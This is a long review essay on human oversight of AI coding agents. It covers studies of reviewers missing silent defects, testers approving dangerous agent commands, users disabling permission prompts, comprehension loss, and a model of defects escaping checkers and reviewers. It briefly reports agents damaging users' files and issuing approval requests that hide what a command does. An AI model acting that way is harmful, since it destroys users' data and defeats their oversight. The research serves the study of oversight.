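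Delaying feedback doesn't necessarily improve students' work either. *A Comparison of Immediate and Scheduled Feedback in Introductory Programming Projects* (Leinonen, Denny and Whalley, 2022) compared two years of a course, each with more than 900 students. In one year, students could get feedback only at two fixed times before the final deadline. In the other, they got it immediately but lost marks after the second submission of each task. The average project mark was 86.8% with scheduled feedback and 88.7% with immediate feedback. The projects differed slightly and the pandemic disrupted the second year, but there is no sign that waiting made the projects much better or worse.

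Kluger and DeNisi's 1996 meta-analysis, which covered many kinds of task, found that feedback improved performance on average but made it worse in more than a third of cases. That is a good reason to ask what kind of feedback people get, not only whether they get any.

### Does less frequent feedback prevent dependence?

Since the 1980s, psychologists who study movement have tested whether learners become dependent on feedback. Someone learning to make a precise arm movement might see after each attempt how far they were from the target. According to the guidance hypothesis, this feedback helps the learner correct errors but does harm if they come to rely on it. They may stop attending to how the movement feels, and so have nothing to guide them when the feedback ends. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* traces the hypothesis to a 1984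 paper by Salmoni and colleagues.

The hypothesis predicts that people who get feedback after every attempt will do better during practice, but worse on a later test without feedback (a retention test), than people who get it less often. Schmidt and Shapiro, in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, a mid-1980s report for the US Army, concluded from six experiments that extra feedback in practice might make learners rely on it too much. One skill they had in mind was marksmanship, where feedback may be poor or absent outside training.

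The best-known support comes from Winstein and Schmidt (1990). In one of their experiments, people who received feedback on only half their practice attempts did better on a retention test a day later than people who received it on every attempt. But another experiment in the same paper did not find that full feedback harmed learning. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) list it among several that failed to show full feedback helping performance during practice and then harming retention. Some of these found no benefit during practice, and others found no harm to retention.

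Studies of more complicated movements raise further doubts. Wulf, Shea and Matschiner (1998), in *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, found that frequent feedback helped people learn slalom movements on a ski simulator. *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, a 2024 experiment on balance, gave four groups feedback on 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of attempts. Only the 67% group improved, both immediately after practice and later. The researchers took this as support for the guidance hypothesis, which predicts that learners given full feedback improve early and then lose the gain, but the full-feedback group showed no early gain.

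*Meta-analysis of the reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning* (McKay, Hussien and colleagues, 2022) combined the experiments and found no significant effect of reducing feedback frequency at any point. It also found that the studies were far too small to detect the effects they tested for. Feedback frequency might still matter, but forty years of research has not established that it does.

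Reviewers can usually choose when to run a checker, but it is unclear whether asking for feedback is better than receiving it automatically. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Controlled Feedback and Behavioral Outcomes in Motor Skill Learning*, combined 29 studies and found that learners who chose when to get feedback did better on later tests. But McKay, Yantha and colleagues (2022) examined the wider practice of letting learners control their training and found strong signs that journals had mostly published favourable results. After correcting for this, they judged the benefit to be small and possibly zero.

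### Which kinds of feedback make people dependent

The best evidence of dependence concerns feedback that supplies the answer, as GPT Base did when it solved problems for students. GPT Tutor could also tell students whether their answers were right, as an autograder does, and their exam results didn't suffer. Automatic verdicts alone therefore don't seem to cause dependence, at least over a few hours of practice, if learners still have to find the solution.

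Easy retries probably add to the problem when guessing can succeed, but the evidence for this is weaker. Baker and colleagues linked rapid guessing to poor learning but didn't show that it was the cause. Baniassad and colleagues reduced the number of attempts, but there too the results didn't show that students learned more. Rewarding students for passing probably matters too, but all the students in the Turkish experiment earned marks for practice, so the results don't show whether they would have copied less without that reward.

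A coding agent combined with a test suite is more like GPT Base than like an autograder. A student whose program fails an autograder's tests must at least decide what to change, while a reviewer can leave that to the agent. In *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*, Rahe and Maalej (2025) observed students who could also leave that decision to an AI. They gave 37 beginners an exercise and a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 that could not solve it directly. Most of the 23 who used the chatbot eventually asked it for a complete solution. Many then repeatedly submitted the faulty code, copied the error message back to the chatbot and asked for a correction.

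In 62% of cases where the chatbot had written code between two submissions, the student's second submission was closer to the chatbot's version than to their earlier attempt. Students without its help tended to improve their programs gradually. A current model would probably solve the exercise at once, so the student would pass sooner but have even less reason to work out what caused the error.

### How far students resemble paid overseers

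Most students in these studies had not yet learned the skill that the feedback might have replaced. A programmer with 15 years' experience has already learned to diagnose failures, and may lose little of that skill by relying on an agent for a few months. The Turkish students, like the developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiments, failed to gain a skill rather than losing one. These studies apply more closely to junior reviewers, and to senior ones who take on an unfamiliar program or language.

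Prior knowledge may also affect who takes shortcuts. In Baker and colleagues' study, all the students who gamed the system heavily had scored 17% or less on the first test. If the same is true at work, reviewers will be most tempted to focus on getting checks to pass when they don't understand the code, which is also when they are least able to notice that a passing change is wrong.

An autograder's score is often a student's grade, so pursuing it can be rational even if the student learns little, whereas an overseer is supposed to use a checker's verdict only as help with a decision. But a student knows that an exam is coming and can prepare for it. An overseer usually keeps the checker and has to work without its help only when it misses a fault, which happens without warning.

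Students in the Turkish experiment didn't notice that they had learned less, even though they had an exam at the end of every session. Reviewers who always have a checker get fewer chances to find out what they can do without one, so asking them whether they still understand the failures they deal with is unlikely to reveal much. Their record of passing work would be no more informative than the students' practice scores were.

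## What people check before accepting an AI agent's work

Reviewers may never learn which faults they missed on the job, so researchers plant faults in an AI agent's work and watch whether reviewers notice them. In 2026, several researchers did this with defective code, dangerous commands and actions nobody had asked for. Surveys from the same year asked developers what they usually check. Their answers are weaker evidence of how well people check, but they concern real work.

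### Silent defects in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Most rated themselves intermediate programmers, while six were beginners and seven advanced. In each task the agent wrote one function, which participants could read, edit and run on their own examples. They could also question the agent and reopen the list of requirements. The code had to pass a set of automated checks before they could submit it. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality and that passing them didn't guarantee the code was correct.

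The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a silent defect in another, and failed the checks in the third, where a comment pointed out the fault. The order varied between participants. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three solutions had turned out.

Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. For 34 of the 43 unresolved defects (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they were wrong (an average of 4.12 in the first round) as when they were right (4.30). Their confidence hardly fell in the second round, even though they had just seen their results.

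Time on the task was a better guide. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also had some sense of how hard they had looked. The sixteen participants who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking almost a point higher, out of five, on the one they resolved, though finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough.

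### Where the checking failed

One task was to work out what each member of a club owed from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them, so a member with a charge of 50 and a refund of 50 would still owe 50. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal this. A test with a cancelled charge might not either, though it would address one of the requirements. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the mistake if the participant realised that the total should be zero. They would then have to correct the code and test it again. Someone could also find the mistake by reading the code carefully.

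Dissanayake and colleagues traced every silent-defect task through these steps, using the participants' messages to the agent, test runs and edits. The 43 unresolved cases ended as follows:

| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
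| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not resolve it | 4 |

Only six of the 71 attempts fit the simplest version of the claim, in which an overseer stops checking after getting a pass. In the other 65, participants looked further, but often without deciding what might be wrong. Some asked the agent to check its own code, which left the agent to decide what might be wrong and gave them little more than another pass. One participant did better by noticing that the supplied example never tested whether the program ignored capital letters. The code failed when they tested this themselves.

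Whether a check counts as general or specific is partly a matter of judgement. One researcher classified all the messages and tests. A second independently classified about a quarter of them and agreed with the first 75% of the time.

The overall success rate also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 participants resolved the refund defect, but only one of 12 resolved a defect that merged back-to-back classes into one booking. Participants were nearly as confident about the bookings (4.08 out of 5) as about the refunds (4.50). More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects, with beginners resolving 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%.

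### Better checking in the second round

People resolved nearly twice as many defects in the second round as in the first, which suggests that supervising an agent did not simply make them less careful. They were no more likely to look beyond the required checks, which they did in 33 of 36 tasks in the first round and 32 of 35 in the second. But more of them tested a specific risk (22, up from 18), and more produced evidence of the defect (20, up from 15). They also got better at interpreting that evidence. In the first round, four of the 15 who had it failed to recognise the defect, compared with one of 20 in the second. After the researchers allowed for differences between tasks, only the gains in recognising and resolving defects were statistically clear.

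The most likely reason is that participants had seen their results. One said that failing a task they thought they had done well "made me think there might be a trap". Practice with the tasks may also have helped. A reviewer at work seldom learns within the hour which of their approvals were mistakes, and has less reason to suspect a trap. The second round therefore shows that some people can check better when they have a reason to, but not that they will improve through experience alone.

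A visible failure might also make people look harder. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when there was a correct task in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure briefly renewed people's attention and that a single success undid this. They call the evidence suggestive because only six people were in the group with a correct task in between.

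There is another reason for doubt. Participants resolved about two in five silent defects whether the defect came before or after the round's visible failure. If extra attention had merely worn off, they should have gone back to resolving about two in five, not one in 11. Perhaps a success after a failure makes people trust the agent more than they did at the start. But the six people may also have been weaker reviewers, and the researchers' adjustment for task difficulty would not correct for that.

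### Approving an agent's commands

A coding agent may also ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Unlike a checker's warnings, these requests cover routine and dangerous commands alike. But like a doctor dismissing alerts, the person answering them gets many interruptions, few of which matter.

In the largest test of how people respond, an Anthropic experiment, only 13.6% of paid testers refused a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and they had little to lose by approving the command because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic wanted to use an automated check instead, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so a low score for people helped its argument.

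Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall in the refusal rate, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% later, compares different people. Fading attention may explain the fall, but unless Anthropic chose at random when each tester would see the command, those who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. A decline during the session also explains only a small part of the failure, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. Many may have already been in the habit of approving requests, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do any harm.

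In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. People can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, but a request to list the files in a folder gives them little to disagree with, so these rates don't measure how carefully people read plans and requests.

Approving requests without reading them can be sensible. Suppose one request in 10,000 would do serious harm and each takes five seconds to read. Someone who reads them all spends about 14 hours for each harmful request they catch. Under the triage rule, this is worthwhile only if the harm is worse than losing 14 hours of work. Losing a company's customer database is easily worse than that, but losing a file that the developer can restore from a backup isn't. The best policy would be to read only the requests that could do lasting damage, if people could pick them out at a glance.

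People often can't check an AI agent's work before accepting it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents damaging people's files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent's request for approval didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine even though the script could contain anything. Because all these reports involve damage, they can't show how often approving a request without reading it causes harm.

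Many users stop permission requests altogether, much as developers switch off a static analyser's rule for a whole project. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules covered almost any command. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off. This is some of the clearest evidence of change over time, but it covers all users together, so it doesn't show whether individuals became less careful or got tired of requests they had never read.

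People do much better when a request is easy to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, such as reading recent bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling, and each request described the action in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of these, spending about eight seconds on each request.

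That rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 13.6%. Users may still welcome an action they haven't requested, and 30 of the 34 people in this group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Eighteen requests are also far fewer than many developers get in a day. But the people in this study weren't experts, so the wording of the requests probably helped.

Yan's results also suggest that the number of approval requests is not the only problem. Another group first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing whether the assistant could always take them, never take them, or had to ask. This group received about 11 requests on average instead of 18, yet blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, but when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Setting rules may have made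 them feel that the assistant was already under control. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the groups may also have differed from the start.

### What developers say they inspect

Developers report checking code more thoroughly than they check commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). When reviewing an agent's code, 63% said they compared it with the requirements, 56% inspected the exact changes and 53% tried to understand the approach behind them. Only 38% said they relied on automated tests. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also sometimes treated passing tests as evidence that code was correct.

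About half of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. But 61% of them also often approved at least one type of command or other action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So knowing that someone reviews code carefully doesn't help much in predicting whether they read permission requests. It may be reasonable to treat the two differently, because a developer can return to the code later, whereas a request interrupts their work and needs an immediate answer. But reviewing the code later may not reveal that an approved action deleted a file or leaked a password.

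Developers in Bangladesh reported reading code less thoroughly. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 people, most of them software engineers, and found that 25% read every line of AI-written code before running it. Another 45% read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% skimmed it or ran it straight away. To check the code, 73% ran it and looked at the output, which was the most common method, and only 27% used unit tests, which test small parts of a program separately. The two surveys may differ mostly because they asked different questions, since someone can carefully review most of the code without reading every line. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the agents.

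In the Bangladeshi survey, 99% of respondents had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who read code more carefully reported this less often, a fairly strong correlation (ρ = −0.53, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). They were also much less likely to accept code because it looked right (ρ = −0.68). Careful readers may be more conscientious in other ways or work on easier programs, which could explain these correlations. But people who rarely read code may never discover many of the bugs they accept, which would make the true relationship between careful reading and accepted bugs stronger than the survey suggests.

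Only about one in nine developers with up to seven years of programming experience read every line, compared with about half of those with eight years or more. This is the opposite of what one would expect if long practice made people complacent. But it doesn't show that individuals become more careful with experience, because developers who learned to program long before AI agents may always have read code more closely.

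Latif and colleagues also watched 14 developers build a small application with their own tools. Some read every file before running anything, while others looked only at what appeared on the screen. One accepted code he doubted because he had already paid for the agent to write it and planned to fix any bugs later. The money already spent is no reason to accept the code, although the cost of another attempt might be. A survey respondent had merged a change after only skimming it because the AI model's description was so confident and persuasive.

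Developers' reports of their own attention call for some caution. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of those surveyed, 70% said they paid close attention to permission requests, but only 48% said they read them carefully, while 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so some may have meant that they read only the important requests. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of their 583 survey submissions as unreliable, mostly because people had finished too quickly.

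### Triage, fading attention or missing skill?

Developers report checking some of an agent's work more closely than the rest. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 70% said they supervised the agent more closely when the work was important or risky. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment said they had put in less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes". Putting in less effort is a sensible response to a laboratory exercise, but it probably lowered the success rate.

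But triage doesn't explain the participants' confidence. Someone who knowingly skips a check to save time should be less sure of the result, yet most participants who missed a defect were confident that the code met every requirement. Wu and colleagues' survey is also hard to reconcile with triage. The 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. They may have had better safeguards elsewhere, but Wu and colleagues found no sign that people who gave agents more freedom added safeguards to compensate.

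Habituation and overload fit permission requests better than they fit code review. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful with requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". This could be habituation, or a reasonable conclusion that similar requests are usually safe. Another said he read nothing when he had three hours to deliver something, which is overload. As with clinical alerts, many people probably experience both. For code, results improved in the second round of Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, whereas habituation would predict a decline, although six tasks may be too few for attention to fade.

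Surrogation, which here would mean believing that correctness is nothing more than passing the checks, has the least support. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, and in more than nine tasks out of ten they looked for further evidence, which they would have had no reason to do if they believed this. A few may still have thought this way. One said that after the test cases and the required checks had passed, "I assumed the solution was correct", but this is closer to automation bias, because the participant took the pass as evidence about the code and not as the goal itself.

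For silent defects, the best explanation is that many participants didn't know where to look, or couldn't tell what the evidence meant. This fits the large number of general checks and the higher success rate of advanced programmers. We can't tell whether participants had lost this skill or never had it, because none of these studies tested people's ability to review code before they began using agents. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI agents resolved about as many defects as everyone else. This is mild evidence against a large loss of skill, but with 36 participants the study could easily have missed a smaller one.

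## How well people understand AI-made work that passes its tests

An agent's work can be correct even if the person who accepted it can't explain how it works. For *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) watched ten experienced web developers use GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, to add features to a golf application of about 67,000 lines that none of them had seen before. The developers could run the project's 136 tests but not read them. In an extreme case, one developer passed 112 tests but scored 0 out of 14 when asked to explain the work, saying, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." Another passed only 31 tests and scored 10. Among the other eight, those in the top half on tests were also in the top half on explanation. The study shows that a developer can do well on one measure and poorly on the other, but it can't establish how often this happens because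 it had only ten participants and scored explanations for only the first two of six tasks.

### An agent that writes the code, or a chatbot that doesn't

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison, randomly assigning 54 computer science students to two kinds of AI help. Some students had an agent that edited their files directly. The rest had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1. The students had 50 minutes to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses, played on a five-by-five board with each player placing two symbols per turn.

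Students with the agent met more of the game's requirements and finished sooner. The researchers then asked each student 12 questions about their own code, of which students could now see only the snippets in the questions. Students with the agent scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, a large effect.

| Question about the student's own code | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which functions, page elements and style rules does it contain? | 70% | 79% |
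| Which of two equivalent snippets comes from it? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

Averaged across the four kinds of question, students scored about 67% with the agent and 84% with the chatbot. But the widest gap is in recognising snippets, and people tend to recognise what they have typed whether or not they understand it. The last kind of question comes closest to diagnosing a failure because it asks for a prediction, and both groups did equally well on it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that students with the agent understood how the website behaved but not the code behind it. The 23-point gap in explaining what a snippet was for is better evidence of a difference in understanding. Students with the agent clearly knew their code less well, but it is less certain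 that they would have been worse at predicting its failures.

The agent also made differences in skill harder to see in the finished work. Among students who used the chatbot, those who had done better on a preliminary quiz about web programming built better games. Among students who used the agent, quiz scores were not clearly related to the quality of the game, but they still predicted how well students understood it. A manager who judged the agent users by their finished games would have had little idea which of them could explain their work.

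Unlike the Turkish pupils with GPT Base, these students had some idea of how much they understood, since their ratings of their own understanding rose and fell with their scores. The chatbot group still preferred the agent for future tasks, rating it 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.7 for the chatbot.

How students reviewed the agent's edits may have mattered too. They could accept the changes file by file, accept them all at once, or send another request, which accepted them automatically. The six students who accepted changes automatically at least once averaged 62% on the comprehension questions, compared with 78% for the seven who accepted them file by file at least once. Those seven had also done better on the preliminary quiz. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for quiz scores, but with so few students it is only suggestive. Even the file-by-file group scored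 below the chatbot average, so reviewing each file may not have been a full substitute for writing the code.

### Extending the code without the agent

The students then had 20 minutes to add three features to their games: another way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. This time everyone had only the chatbot. Students who had used the agent earlier did about four percentage points better on average, but the uncertainty ranged from 16 points worse to 24 points better.

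The result reversed when Balepur and colleagues controlled for how good each game had been at the start. Among students with equally good games, those who had used the agent did worse at extending them. In a further analysis, the researchers estimated that the agent's better starting code added about 18 points to the extension score, while the students' weaker comprehension took away about 20, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

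The evidence for this reversal is weaker than the evidence for the gap in comprehension, which comes directly from random assignment. Almost any student could get an excellent game from the agent, but a student who made one with the chatbot was probably a strong programmer, so comparing students with equally good games may set stronger programmers against weaker ones. The researchers adjusted for scores on the preliminary quiz, but 12 multiple-choice questions can't capture every difference in ability. The chatbot group had also spent up to 50 minutes with the chatbot already, while the others had only a five-minute warm-up. Both problems would make the agent look worse for later work than it was.

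### Learning a new library with AI help

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether developers learned a skill they could carry over to other programs, which is different from understanding one program. The 52 developers had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, and half of them, chosen at random, had access to a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

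The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, about three-quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.01). Anthropic's summary of the experiment gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it did not. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions. Developers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned to debug.

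Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in very different ways:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
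| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as developers without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. Asking for explanations may protect learning, but people chose for themselves how to use the assistant, and those curious enough to ask questions might have scored well anyway. The weaker half of the group without AI would also have scored below that group's average. To find out whether asking for explanations protects learning, researchers would have to randomly assign people to ask for them or not.

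The four people in the last row most resemble the reviewer who keeps sending the error message back until the test passes. They learned the least and took the longest, although a current agent would probably have saved them the time. The first row is more encouraging, although it includes only two people. They worked almost exactly like those who had the assistant write everything, but then asked about the code until they understood it.

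Neither experiment tested participants again after the first day, and evidence over longer periods is less direct. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao argues that AI slows learning when it replaces practice but may speed it up when it adds to practice, so two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work with different skills. The records fit the idea that the programmers who get into supervised competitions that ban AI are those who used AI to add to their practice.

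Developers report gains as well as losses. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft. Some said they had learned new skills with AI, and about 37% described taking on work that had been beyond their reach. The survey didn't measure what they could do alone, and a developer can produce a new kind of work with AI without understanding it.

### Fewer comments on more code

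Bodkin and colleagues found that review comments per line halved between the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common, and the period from October 2025 to June 2026. This is only indirect evidence of how closely people read code, because researchers can rarely quiz reviewers at work. The team collected accepted changes from 2,135 open-source projects run by 224 organisations with AI work. For every change that someone other than its author had reviewed, they counted the comments attached to particular lines. They capped comments per reviewer and lines per change so that a few unusual cases could not dominate, and separately analysed 42 accounts that submitted changes in bulk.

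In early 2024, reviewers wrote 3.96 comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, they wrote 1.82 for changes with no sign of AI use and 1.44 for changes with signs of it. People still reviewed about 79% of the changes with no sign of AI use, slightly more than in early 2024, so a manager who tracked only whether someone had reviewed each change would have missed the drop in comments.

Much of the fall in comments per line comes from longer changes. According to a recalculation from the monthly figures, the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to about 600, and those with signs of AI use averaged about 770. Comments per reviewed change fell from about 1.45 to 1.10, a drop of only a quarter. The rate per line is the better measure if every line needs the same attention, but the line count includes automatically generated files, which people rarely need to read closely.

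A comment is also an uncertain sign of understanding, because a reviewer may understand a clear change and have nothing to add, or may discuss it with the author in a call. AI reviewers may now catch the small mistakes that people used to comment on. Some coding tools leave no trace, so many changes with no sign of AI use may contain AI-written code, and comparing them with changes that do show AI use can't isolate its effect. New projects joining the data over time don't explain the decline, because 332 projects that were active throughout showed a similar one. The figures make it likely that people examine each line less closely than they did in 2024, but they don't show that the same reviewers understand less.

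### Losing the practice needed to step in

Reviewers who examine less code get less practice at working out what unfamiliar code does. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar loss of practice in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed industrial plants and aircraft where designers automated whatever they could and left people to handle the rest, including rare emergencies. To diagnose an emergency, operators need to know how the process behaves. They learn this by controlling the process and seeing the results, and they recall it poorly if they seldom use it. Automation takes away this practice, yet operators need more skill than normal when they step in, because something unusual has usually happened. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training.

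She also doubted that people could check the computer's decisions as it made them. If a plant uses a computer because it can consider more factors than an operator can, and do so faster, the operator can't verify each decision and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. A reviewer who sees only passing tests is in a similar position.

In 1983, many of the people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. Software may now be in a similar position, because most senior reviewers learned to diagnose failures by writing and debugging their own programs. Some are already giving up that work. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

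Reviewers often have more time than plant operators. An operator who takes over must know what the plant is doing at that moment, and Bainbridge noted that operators might come in up to half an hour early to get a feel for it. A reviewer can often undo a faulty change and then take hours to read the code. But the extra time only helps if the reviewer can still understand the code. Shen and Tamkin's results support Bainbridge's point that people acquire the knowledge this requires through use, but don't show that experienced reviewers lose it.

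### Nobody understands every layer

Programmers already depend on much that they can't explain. Few could describe how their compiler turns code into processor instructions, or how the processor executes them. If that is acceptable, it may seem arbitrary to insist that they understand code an agent wrote.

Overseers can't be expected to understand everything. Even Bodkin and colleagues, who want auditors to test whether AI researchers understand their own work, would not require the researchers to explain why a model behaves as it does. They would also accept a good answer from any one of the people responsible.

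But relying on software one doesn't understand is much safer when other people understand it and have used it heavily, as they have with compilers. Millions of programs pass through the same compiler, so someone has probably already run into most of its serious faults, and specialists understand it well enough to repair them. By contrast, an agent may have written a change to one company's billing program this morning, and if the reviewer doesn't understand it, perhaps nobody does.

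An overseer who doesn't understand the code can often have the agent explain or repair it, and this will work more often as agents improve. Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026), in *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, tested six agents on artificial programming tasks of increasing size. The agents stayed nearly perfect on most tasks, often by writing small scripts to do the work. But when they had to combine the shared logic of two pieces of code while preserving small differences between them, their accuracy fell sharply as the code grew. Newer agents may manage this too. But an overseer who relies on the agent's understanding will have no help with the code it still can't handle, and that code is also likely to be the hardest for a person who is out of practice.

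### When a good test is enough

A test can replace understanding when it checks everything that matters about the result. Suppose an agent writes a program that sorts a list of customers by name. If the new list is in order and contains exactly the same customers as the old one, it is correct, however the program works. The program can run this check every time it sorts a list. Most test suites are weaker because they try a limited number of examples, and people have to assume that other cases will work too. Debian's flawed random numbers would have passed the usual tests. Even the sorting check covers only the list, so it would still pass if the program also sent the customers' names to a stranger.

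A weaker test may be enough if people will notice a failure quickly and can undo it easily. Bainbridge similarly distinguished processes that can shut down from those, such as an aircraft in flight, that have to keep going. She also recognised that some failures happen too fast for anyone to help, however well they understand the system. Those need a reliable automatic response, and she thought people should not build the process if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

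Overseers can also put off understanding a change until something goes wrong. Suppose understanding a change takes 20 minutes today but 100 minutes a year from now, when everyone has forgotten the details. Waiting saves time if fewer than one change in five needs an explanation. Waiting makes sense for a prototype that the team will soon throw away. But the calculation assumes that someone will notice the failure, have 100 minutes to spare when it happens, and still be able to diagnose it.

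A billing program may meet none of these conditions. If it rounds invoices wrongly, customers may pay the wrong amounts for months before anyone complains. Undoing the change would correct future invoices but wouldn't refund anyone. To issue refunds, the company would need to know which customers it had overcharged and by how much, and someone would have to understand what the program did to work that out.

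## How an error gets past both the checker and the reviewer

A rounding fault in a billing program can reach customers in two ways. Either the tests and the reviewer both miss it, or the tests catch it and someone gets them to pass without fixing it. Counting the faults that reach customers each way shows when a better checker would increase the total.

### Counting the defects that escape

Suppose a batch of work contains D defects. The checker flags a share c of them and misses D(1 − c). The reviewer finds a share r of those it missed, so D(1 − c)(1 − r) escape. Someone also gets a share s of the flagged defects to pass without repair, which adds another Dcs. The total number that escape is

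D[(1 − c)(1 − r) + cs]

The values below are illustrative, with D = 100:

| Checker flags (c) | Reviewer finds among the rest (r) | Flagged defects passed without repair (s) | Defects that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 18 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 26 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 19 |

If there are 100 defects, the checker catches a fraction c of them, and the reviewer finds half of the rest, raising c from 0.7 to 0.8 cuts the number that escape from 15 to 10. But if the better checker makes the reviewer relax and find only a tenth of the remaining defects, 18 escape. If a tenth of the flagged defects also pass without repair, the total rises to 26.

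With subscript 1 for the old checker and 2 for the new one, the improvement makes the whole system worse when

(1 − c₂)(1 − r₂) + c₂s₂ > (1 − c₁)(1 − r₁) + c₁s₁

When people repair everything the checker flags (s = 0), a better checker still lets more defects through if the share the reviewer misses grows by a larger factor than the share the checker misses shrinks. Suppose there are 100 defects and c, the share the checker flags, rises from 0.7 to 0.8. The checker now misses 20 defects instead of 30. If the reviewer used to miss half of the remaining defects and now misses three-quarters, 15 escape both before and after, so the benefit is gone. Once the checker flags more than 85 defects, fewer than 15 escape even if the reviewer finds nothing. A good enough checker can therefore make up for a completely inattentive reviewer, but only if people repair what it flags. With s at 0.1, ten defects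 escape even when the checker flags all 100.

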